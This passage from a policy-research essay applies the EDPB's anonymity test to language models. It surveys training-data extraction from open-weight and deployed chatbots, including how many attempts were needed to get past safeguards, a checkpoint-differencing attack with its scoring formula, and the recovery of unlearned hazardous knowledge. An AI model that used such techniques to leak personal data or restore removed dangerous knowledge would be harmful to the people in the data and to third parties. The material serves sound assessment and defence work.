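The objective factors are nearly the same as for datasets, differing mainly in that the assessor examines the training procedure and the model as well as the data. The EDPB also kept the 2014 opinion's versions of the isolation, linkage and inference criteria. It thought models very likely to need a thorough evaluation of the risks, because extraction and inference are known problems. Authorities are supposed to use the most recent guidelines, so the criteria in the 2026 draft would presumably replace the 2014 versions once the EDPB adopts a final version.

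### The tests and documents the EDPB asks for

An authority shouldn't accept a claim of anonymity unless the developer has given it sufficient evidence. The EDPB lists what this evidence might include, but no item is compulsory or conclusive, and a developer may use other methods that protect people equally well.

As part of the evidence, authorities should look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data, and whether it used techniques that stop a model from fitting individual examples too closely. They give particular weight to privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Audits and code reviews can confirm that the developer did what it had planned.

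The rest comes from attacking the finished model. The EDPB names the following attacks, mostly without defining them, so the explanations here follow common usage:

- membership inference, which finds out whether a certain person's data was in the training set
- attribute inference, which works out an unknown fact about a person, such as an illness
- exfiltration, which takes data out of the model without permission
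- regurgitation, where the model's output reproduces training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model to the kind of data it learned from
- reconstruction, which rebuilds training records

The EDPB adds that a model's resistance to well-known attacks, even all six, does not show that it would resist others.

Ideally, the developer's documents include:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary
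- the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one or should have one
- the measures it took when designing the model, for each source of training data, with the threat model (who might attack and how) and the risk assessments behind them
- the measures it took at every stage of the model's life to keep personal data out or to check that none was there
- evidence of resistance to attack, including the ratio of training data to weights, estimates of the likelihood of identification, the test results, and who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly
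- what it told the model's users and the people in the data, especially about remaining risks

If an authority can't confirm from all this that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. It doesn't need to show that anyone has extracted data.

### Hamburg's opposing view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, had come to the opposite conclusion. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024), published to stimulate debate, argued that large language models store no personal data. On this view, a company that only stores a model isn't processing personal data, and nobody can demand that the company delete personal data from the model. People would still have rights over what users type into a chatbot and what comes out.

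The HmbBfDI based its argument on how models process text. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about her. Training then adjusts the relationships between tokens, so that "Mü" is likely to be followed by "ller" in some contexts and by "he" in others, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. The HmbBfDI regarded these relationships as information about language. It contrasted tokens with the IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, because each of those relates to a particular person. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

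If that is right, an attacker's abilities are irrelevant, because the model contains nothing about a person to find. The HmbBfDI had a fallback argument in case extraction attacks suggested otherwise. Because a model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence, an attacker needs a copy of that data to check the outputs against, as well as expertise and time. Extraction might therefore take disproportionate effort. It might also be illegal in Germany, in which case it wouldn't count as a means reasonably likely to be used.

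The argument about tokens is weak because it relies on examining them one at a time. Nobody could learn anything about a patient from a single character in a medical file either. The question is whether the weights as a whole make a particular statement about Mia Müller far more likely than it would be if the model had not been trained on it. Under the EDPB's test, a model is not anonymous if even one person's data can be recovered from it, although the HmbBfDI was right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set.

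The fallback argument is better because it applies the legal test, but it depends on facts that can change. The HmbBfDI knew of a 2023 attack that cost only 200 dollars in queries, but objected that this figure left out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing outputs with nine terabytes of text. Researchers need that comparison to prove where an output came from, but a stalker who gets an address from a chatbot can check it by going there. A criminal ban also does little to stop attackers in countries where it has no effect, as the EDPB recognises in its 2026 draft.

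Paulina Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, agreed with the EDPB when Germany's federal data protection authority consulted on the question. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), she argued that researchers are constantly trying to extract personal data from public general-purpose models, and succeeding, so at least some people are reasonably likely to be identified. She didn't claim that every model from which data can be extracted is personal data, since extraction may be too unlikely in practice, and she acknowledged that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically.

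The Hamburg authority has since dropped its position. In May 2025 the HmbBfDI warned Facebook and Instagram users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that models incorporate training data irrevocably and that nobody can currently remove its influence. This warning fits poorly with the authority's earlier paper, although influence isn't quite the same as stored personal data. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly abandoned its position at a court hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion has replaced the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies it.

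The annual report also describes how the authority reviewed LLMoin, a text assistant for public administration. The HmbBfDI found that filters and standing instructions to the model limited the risk of extraction sufficiently, because only a restricted group of staff would use it. The authority didn't declare the model anonymous, and it might not have accepted this kind of suppression for a public chatbot.

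### Measuring how likely extraction is

Much of this disagreement is about how difficult extraction is, which experiments can help settle. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, checked 1,800 outputs that it suspected were copied from the training data, and found that 604 were. Some contained names and contact details. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr carried out the 200-dollar attack that the HmbBfDI discussed. A simple, repetitive prompt caused ChatGPT to drop its conversational style, and the team recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text.

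Whether an attack works can depend on luck, because a language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The same prompt may produce a memorised telephone number once and something else the next time. If one sample yields the target with probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one sample fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* samples fail. With *p* = 0.001, an attacker needs 693 samples for a 50% chance of at least one success and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. A tester who stops after 100 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. A report of failed extraction is therefore of little use unless it includes the number of attempts.

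Someone who has the weights can calculate *p* without generating any samples. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 numbers, the probability of each token given everything before it:

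*p* = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prompt, tokens 1 to 49)

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% probability, the product *p* is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues' experiments test whether one can conclude from a model's outputs that its weights hold specific training text, which the HmbBfDI had doubted. Their interest was copyright, and novels aren't personal data, but the same question arises. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training, and tested 14 models whose weights are public. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated *p* at every step. A book the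 length of *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages.

To rule out coincidence, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, a model that hadn't been trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. The HmbBfDI's suggestion that outputs might match training data by chance doesn't explain passages that a model reproduces with a probability of 0.1% or more.

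The next table shows what share of two books lies in passages above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model and book | *p* of at least 1% | *p* of at least 10% | *p* of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
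| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Across random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%, yet the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average like this can't satisfy the EDPB's test, because the likelihood of extracting personal data has to be insignificant for every person. A developer would have to look for the worst cases, which a random sample may miss.

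How much an attacker can extract also depends heavily on what they already have. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Under the anonymity test, the longer prompt counts as additional information, so a tester who tries only short prompts may underestimate what a well-informed attacker could extract. Even 800-token prompts failed to extract some of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

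An attacker couldn't practically copy a book this way, since the prompts would require half of its text. So the researchers also tried to recover the first *Harry Potter* from its opening words alone. They used about 100 lines of ordinary code to search for the most probable continuation instead of sampling. Their only other help was to insert chapter headings where the model would have stopped. The output was almost identical to the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. They note that such a search can sometimes produce in one attempt a passage that would take about 1,000 random samples. The sampling formula can therefore overstate how hard an attack is.

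The results may overstate the risk to an ordinary person. Popular books and quotations appear on the internet many times, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text. A private telephone number may appear only once. The study shows that weights can hold long texts nearly word for word, but it does not estimate how often they hold personal details.

### Extraction from deployed chatbots

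Researchers can do less with a commercial model, because they see only its answers and the provider tries to block copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the beginning of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or the budget ran out. They then measured how much of the book the model had reproduced in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

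| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* recovered | Attempts to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These results are from the best single runs, and the settings differed between models, so they don't rank the models. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They told the companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

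Under the EDPB's opinion, this is evidence about retrieval through queries. For two of the models the attacker needed no special skill, which weakens the HmbBfDI's old argument about disproportionate effort. The result for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and a refusal doesn't show whether the rest of the book is in the weights. The low figure may therefore be the result of suppression alone.

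Copyright courts have begun to consider whether a model itself contains a work. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling then under appeal, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which found that both text memorised in a model and text the model outputs can be infringing copies. The court rejected the idea that a work disappears when training turns it into numbers. As a copyright ruling, it doesn't decide what counts as personal data.

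### A retrained model and its older version

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can extract data from the forget set even after a model is retrained without it, if the attacker also has the earlier version. Researchers often treat retraining as the gold standard because nobody should be able to extract data that the model wasn't trained on.

Their attack compares the two models' predictions. Unlike a relearning attack, it involves no further training. Since the models differ only in whether they saw the forget set, a word that the old model considers much more likely than the new one probably comes from that set. For each possible next token, the attacker calculates a score:

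score = log P(new) + *w* · (log P(old) − log P(new))

P(old) and P(new) are the probabilities that the two models give the token. If *w* is 1, the score is the old model's prediction. A larger *w* exaggerates the difference between the models, and the researchers used values of 1.4 and 2. Suppose the old model continues a patient's record with "asthma" at 30% and "diabetes" at 20%, while the new model gives 30% and 5%. The old model would choose asthma. With *w* = 2, the attack chooses diabetes because its probability fell when the record was left out. To avoid producing nonsense, the attack ignores tokens to which the old model gives an extremely low probability.

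Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, then fine-tuned the original models again without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first part of each omitted passage, usually half a sentence, and had to produce the rest exactly.

| Dataset and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
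| News articles, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies, Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

In a further experiment with artificial medical records, an attacker who knew a patient's name and date of birth got no exact matches from the new model alone, 14% from the old one and 21% from the two together. The retrained model worked as intended, but publishing it made the leak from the old version worse, so the attacker could recover more after the deletion than before it.

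The researchers tested defences and found that adding unrelated data ten times the size of the forget set reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise to the training worked better, but enough noise to stop most of the extra leakage also destroyed most of what the model had learned from the data it was meant to keep. The figures may not apply to the largest models, because the experiments used small models and datasets and the attack gained less when the old model had memorised the data thoroughly.

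Pesch also cites research suggesting that removing some people's data from a model can make it easier to extract the data of those who remain.

Wu and colleagues don't discuss the legal test, but an old checkpoint (a saved version of a model) fits the test's definition of additional information because it lies outside the model under assessment and helps the attacker succeed. Saved probabilities from an API can serve the same purpose if the provider showed them to users. An assessor would therefore need to know which earlier versions the developer released and who may have kept them.

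The biology papers in these experiments were harmless ones from the WMDP collection, so the results don't show that anyone can recover hazardous knowledge this way. With open weights, an attacker may not need to recover it, because anyone who kept a copy of the model from before the unlearning can ask that copy the dangerous question.

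## Translating the legal test to hazardous knowledge

Applying the anonymity test to hazardous knowledge requires a counterpart for each element of the test. The left column of the table lists the legal elements as the EDPB uses them, and the right column lists proposed counterparts, which have no legal force.

| In data protection law | For hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|
| The given data (the data under assessment) | The weights or the service, as the developer released them |
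| The person | A fact, a procedure or a capability |
| Identification | Recovery accurate enough to act on |
| Additional information | Textbooks, papers, other models and earlier checkpoints |
| The recipient | Anyone with API, fine-tuning or weight access |
| No Record Isolation | Nobody can retrieve a single removed fact from the model |
| No Linkage | Nobody can complete the removed knowledge by combining the model with outside sources |
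| No Inference | Nobody can derive the removed knowledge from what the model kept |

"Nobody" here is shorthand for no relevant entity using means reasonably likely to be used. The factors for judging those means, such as cost, time and technology, apply unchanged to hazardous knowledge because they describe attackers rather than data.

### From data and people to models and knowledge

A developer may release a model's weights or a service built around them, and each needs its own claim. A service can include filters, standing instructions and a web search tool, so its answers may leave out knowledge that is in the weights or include knowledge that isn't. If the service passes the test only because of its filters, the developer has shown only that the filters suppress the knowledge.

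In the translated test, whatever the developer says it removed takes the place of the person. This may be a fact, a procedure or a capability. A fact is a single statement, such as which mutation gives a virus a certain property. A procedure is a series of steps. A capability is the ability to complete a class of tasks, such as finding security flaws in unfamiliar software. Barez and colleagues describe knowledge as typically localised, and capabilities as emerging when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A fact is therefore the closest match to a person, and a capability is the loosest.

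Identification requires a result that the attacker can rely on, but not certainty. For hazardous knowledge, the attacker needs a result good enough to act on. If that result is a procedure, the model must get every step right that the attacker couldn't correct unaided. If there are ten such steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are an easier test, because a real attacker has no list of four answers to choose from. *Deep Ignorance* found that picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

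Whether an unreliable answer counts as recovery depends on how easily the attacker can check it. In the EDPB's salary example, one of the attacker's figures was correct, but the attacker could not tell which. Someone with twenty candidate programs for breaking into a computer can run them all to see which work, whereas testing twenty candidate laboratory protocols takes materials, skill and time for each one.

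Additional information is whatever the attacker brings, including an earlier checkpoint of the kind Wu and colleagues exploited or the texts used in a relearning attack. With datasets, finding the additional information is usually harder than processing it, and the same may be true of models. *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can cheaply run a few thousand more, and predicts that good training material will be the bottleneck. The paper's own attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Material that is actually dangerous may be harder to put together.

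The recipient is anyone with access to the model. API customers can send prompts, customers of a fine-tuning service can also train the model without seeing its weights, and people who hold the weights can do whatever they like with them. The chain of means is especially important for open weights because one skilled person can restore the knowledge and upload the result, after which an unskilled person only has to download it. So the developer can't defend an open-weight release by arguing that most users lack the skills to attack it.

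### Isolation, linkage and inference in a model

For an AI model, the equivalent of isolating a record is retrieving one removed fact using only the model. The fact may come out indirectly as well as in answer to a direct question. A model that no longer states where a woman was born might still name the river that runs through her birthplace. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes such multi-hop questions, which use the removed fact as an intermediate step. In its tests, facts leaked through alternative lines of reasoning, and recovery attacks sometimes worked better on multi-hop questions than on direct ones. The tests covered only explicit facts and were mainly in English, so they don't show whether a model might leak more when it reasons in another language.

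For an AI model, linkage means combining the model with outside sources. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the activations on harmful text, mostly couldn't use the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt.

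Success with the abstract is weak evidence that anything dangerous remained in the weights, because the abstract contained the answer. The researchers note that a person who can search for such texts may gain little from the model. A better test of linkage would use sources that are not enough without the model. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't fully understand it, and a model that explains the difficult parts. In another of their examples, the user lacks only the details of a single chemical reaction, harmless in isolation, and the model supplies them. The result depends on what the user already knows, so the assessor has to specify this before testing.

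The third criterion, inference, has to be stricter for hazardous knowledge than it is in law. The legal version doesn't count conclusions that come from general knowledge, but the translated version must count them too. Bogen and colleagues observe that the contents of a high school chemistry curriculum are enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Such a formula is just as useful to an attacker whether the model derived it or memorised it.

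### Targets without sharp edges

Assessors may disagree about whether anyone can identify a person, but they know who that person is. A capability has no definite boundary, and Bogen and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to draw one will remove too little or too much. Their example is an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still produce something that looks like Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of him. Removing everything that might contribute to such a picture would also remove a great deal unrelated to Mickey Mouse.

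*Deep Ignorance* avoided having to define its own target by using an existing benchmark, WMDP's biology questions. It acknowledges that a real deployment would need precise boundaries and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas for attackers to exploit. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise the target several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear.

The test can be adapted for facts and procedures if the developer limits its claim to a written list of them. The claim is then false if any item on the list can be recovered, just as a dataset is not anonymous if one person in it can be identified. For a capability, the developer can list tasks that the model should no longer be able to complete, and the assessor can try similar tasks that the developer hasn't seen. The test doesn't work for a claim such as "this model cannot help anyone make a biological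 weapon", because nobody has agreed which outputs would refute it.

A detailed list of dangerous knowledge is itself dangerous to publish. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution. A developer could publish the topics and give the full list only to an independent assessor.

### Dual-use knowledge that has to stay

Anonymisation often works because the useful part of the data differs from the part that identifies people. A medical researcher studying how a disease progresses rarely needs the patients' names. Hazardous knowledge often can't be divided like this, since the same detail about how a virus spreads may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

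Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new contexts. Filtering is also imprecise. The stricter of the two *Deep Ignorance* filters removed documents with at least two terms from a blocklist that included words like "pathogen", or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, so a stronger model might show a loss.

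The idea of relevant entities offers a partial solution. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The knowledge would then be available to a vetted virologist but not to untrusted users, much as the bank creditors' comments could be personal data for the agency but anonymous for Deloitte. This works when the provider controls access to the model, but not when the weights are open, because everyone downloads the same file. A developer that publishes weights has to decide what knowledge to leave in for all users at once, and the anonymity test doesn't help with that decision.

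### Rebuilding removed knowledge by reasoning

Barez and colleagues give examples of rebuilding in which a model derives a removed chemical synthesis from harmless chemistry, or a removed method of attacking software from basic programming. A model might also find another way to make the same substance, so removing one procedure doesn't necessarily remove the outcome. Barez and colleagues ran no experiments on this.

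An early experiment showed that models can infer a fact that no training document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, though GPT-4 did better. The model already knew about Paris, so the experiment shows that it could connect hints to existing knowledge, not that it could rediscover something it had lost.

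Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested rediscovery more directly, using harmless knowledge. They used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the suppressed algorithm. The models could run code and revise their solutions, and had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table shows some success rates for Gemma-4-12B after unlearning.

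| Algorithm and its purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of consecutive numbers) | 98.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searching text) | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Hierholzer (a route using every connection once) | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |

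Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and the nine they missed were mostly the more difficult ones. With step-by-step hints, the two models that reason before answering recovered all 20 at least once. Under the translated test, success without hints counts as inference and success with detailed hints counts as linkage. The developer of a model like these could claim that nobody can derive Strassen's algorithm from it unaided, but not that the model is useless to someone who has a description of the method.

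Some of the successes may reflect memory rather than reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning doesn't guarantee removal, and they treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could reinvent. The models had forgotten Dijkstra's algorithm least, for instance. Only 74% of Gemma's answers about it revealed nothing, compared with 95% for Kadane's. The models could also check their work by running it, an advantage that an attacker in biology wouldn't have.

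The failures don't show that rediscovery is impossible. If the attempts are independent, 128 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The strongest current models are also far more capable than the ones in this experiment. And a model may fail for lack of a cue, such as an algorithm's name, which an attacker who knows it can supply. In a separate test without unlearning, Zhao and colleagues stopped models from writing the algorithm's name, and the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

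Some researchers now define unlearning to include preventing reconstruction. For models that write out their reasoning, *REDaCT* (2026) defines the aim as preventing the forgotten information from being revealed or indirectly reconstructed in that reasoning. An assessor therefore has to read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

The test can be adapted to detect whether a model rebuilds removed knowledge, provided the assessor reports rebuilt knowledge separately from knowledge left in the weights. Comparing the model with one that never learned the knowledge can help distinguish the two. But removal is not a lasting safeguard for anything that follows from general science, because the developer would have to remove the science too. Removal is more promising for knowledge that reasoning alone can't supply, such as a laboratory measurement or an arbitrary design choice.

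### Harm to third parties

The wording of the test is easy to adapt. The EDPB asks whether an inference could affect a person's rights or interests, and an assessor can ask instead whether the recovered knowledge could help someone cause serious harm. Enforcement is harder because the test relates to data about people, who have rights over that data, including a right to have it erased in many cases. The possible victims of a recovered procedure are strangers who don't know that the model exists, and no individual is in a position to demand that the developer delete anything. The anonymity test gives nobody else that role, so a regulator, an independent assessor or some other body would need the authority to challenge a claim.

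A single recovery may also be catastrophic. The EDPB considers how likely identification is from each relevant entity's perspective, but a small chance for each person can become a large chance across many people. If 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of recovering a procedure, and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Evaluators can adapt the test by combining the chances of everyone with access and setting a threshold that depends on how severe the harm would be.

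### A template for a complete claim

A developer could state a complete claim in one sentence:

*[These facts, procedures or tasks] cannot be recovered from [this version, released in this form] by [these people, with this access] using [this much time, money, skill, data and computing power] until [this date or event].*

The EDPB tells organisations not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it. By analogy, a developer should say "removed" only if the claim holds for people who have the model's weights, and "suppressed" if it holds only for what users see.

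*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to a complete claim than most work on the subject, and its results fill in nearly all of the template.

| Part of the claim | What the *Deep Ignorance* experiments support |
|---|---|
| What was removed | The knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, which stands in for more dangerous knowledge |
| From which release | Published weights of language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data and not tuned for chat |
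| Against whom | People who fine-tune the weights, but not those who also put relevant papers in the prompt |
| With what resources | Up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors |
| Until when | No date given |

Even this claim needs qualifying, because the models resisted the attacks substantially but not completely. The researchers add that their attacks set only a lower bound on what the best possible attack could recover.

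The missing date matters because a claim can become false without any change to the model. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough, and a security incident may be a reason to reassess whether the data is still anonymous. For a model, the corresponding events include the leak of an earlier checkpoint, a more efficient method of relearning, and the release of another model that can supply the missing steps. Since a developer can't take back published weights, it needs to consider before publication how long the claim is likely to hold.

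## Choosing between a realistic attacker and the worst case

To make a complete removal claim, a developer has to specify who cannot recover the knowledge. The developer can fill that place in the template with a list of plausible attackers or with "anyone, by any method". The second claim is more valuable to the public but much harder to support.

Privacy researchers have argued about the same choice for years. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, describe a debate between formalists and pragmatists. Formalists want a rigorous definition of privacy that holds in nearly any context. Pragmatists assess the data in the context where it will be used, and count contracts and access controls as part of the protection. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from a few well-known datasets.

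### The Netflix ratings

In October 2006, Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict what people would like. It had replaced the subscribers' names with numbers, and it assured them that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find them in the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker could re-identify a person in an anonymised set of film ratings from a handful of those ratings. The attacker knows a few films the person has watched and roughly when, perhaps from a chat at work. A program scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people rated. It reports a match only if the best record scores clearly higher than the second best.

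| What the attacker knows | Share of subscribers the attacker can identify |
|---|---|
| Two ratings, with dates accurate to 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to 14 days | 99% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of them possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

The attack works because people's tastes vary so much that most of the half million records don't closely resemble any other. No single rating identifies anyone, so Netflix could not have prevented the attack by deleting a few columns. The EDPB cites this attack in its 2026 draft when warning that inaccuracies in a dataset may be too small to prevent linkage.

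Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the method with real outside information, using a few dozen public profiles from the film website IMDb. They matched two of them to Netflix records with near certainty, and the records included films that hinted at one person's politics and religion. They presented this as a proof of concept and warned that it did not show what percentage of IMDb users an attacker could identify. Customers sued Netflix in 2009, and the company settled and cancelled a second contest.

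### The figures each side uses

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm drew on Netflix and similar cases to argue that nobody can predict what outside information an attacker will have, so regulators should assume that the attacker has whatever is needed. In one of those cases, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching supposedly anonymous data with a voter list that cost 20 dollars. Sweeney calculated that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to identify 87% of Americans, though a later study put the figure at 61 to 63%. However, Ohm didn't want the law to rely on mathematics alone. He proposed that regulators weigh human factors such as motive and trust, and restrict the flow of data.

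In 2014 Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a defence of de-identification. ITIF's announcement (ITIF, 2014) called it a myth that nobody can completely strip identities out of a dataset. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) attacked the paper point by point, and El Emam and Arbuckle replied in *De-Identification*. The two sides often used very different figures for the same data.

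| Dataset | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix ratings | 0.0004% (2 of 480,189 subscribers) | 68% to 99%, for an attacker who knows two to eight ratings |
| Washington State hospital records | 0.0058% (35 of about 600,000 records) | 43% (35 of 81 patients named in news stories) |
| Heritage Health Prize insurance claims | about 1% | 12.5% |

In the first two rows, the lower figure is the number of people identified divided by the number of people in the dataset, including those the researchers never looked for. Cavoukian and El Emam (2014), in *De-identification Protocols*, calculate it this way for the hospital records. Such a figure measures the researchers' effort more than the protection the data gives anyone. The 43% is more informative about a patient whose hospital stay was in the news, but most hospital stays are never reported there.

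The third row shows a real disagreement about attackers. El Emam's team had de-identified the claims for a public contest and estimated the probability of identifying a person at 0.0084. The team assumed, for example, that an attacker wouldn't know whether a patient's heart attack came before or after a broken arm. The organisers asked Narayanan to attack the data before its release. He assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and got a figure about fifteen times as high. El Emam and Arbuckle object that this attacker would have to know seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, though most patients don't know many of their own. They add that Narayanan did not identify anyone. He and Felten conclude that any such estimate depends on arbitrary assumptions and is at best a weak lower bound.

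The best evidence for the defenders is a review of 14 known attacks. In 12 of them, according to Cavoukian and El Emam, the data had not been properly de-identified. AOL, for instance, had published search queries in which people had typed their own names. In one of the two attacks on properly de-identified data, the researchers correctly identified only 0.013% of the records. But the review covers only published attacks, and Narayanan and Felten say most re-identification work is too simple for a journal to accept.

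Barth-Jones (2015), another defender, criticises re-identification researchers for not fully specifying their threat models and for demanding absolute guarantees. In a column summarised by the IAPP, he compares de-identification to door locks and seatbelts, which people value although they sometimes fail. That is reasonable if the owner can replace a weak lock, but nobody can take back published data. In *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) expect such data to become more vulnerable as re-identification techniques improve and other datasets appear.

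Gadotti and colleagues report that most researchers no longer consider de-identification a valid or promising approach for detailed records of individuals, although it remains popular in practice. They recommend combining formal guarantees with tests against actual attacks rather than relying on the guarantees alone.

### What carries over to models

Two of the defenders' arguments apply to hazardous knowledge, with different results. El Emam and Arbuckle point out that identifying one person doesn't show that an attacker could identify the rest, just as curing one patient doesn't show that a drug will cure everyone. They contrast this with hacking, where a method that works on one system works on every identical system. Published weights are like those identical systems, because everyone downloads the same file. Once somebody publishes a working relearning attack, anyone with the same material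 and computing power can repeat it, so it shouldn't be reassuring that few people have tried.

They also argue that a successful attack on badly protected data doesn't discredit good protection. This argument does help developers. A few training examples can reverse RMU, but that is no evidence about a model whose developer filtered the training data, so an evaluator has to test the method the developer used.

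### Differential privacy

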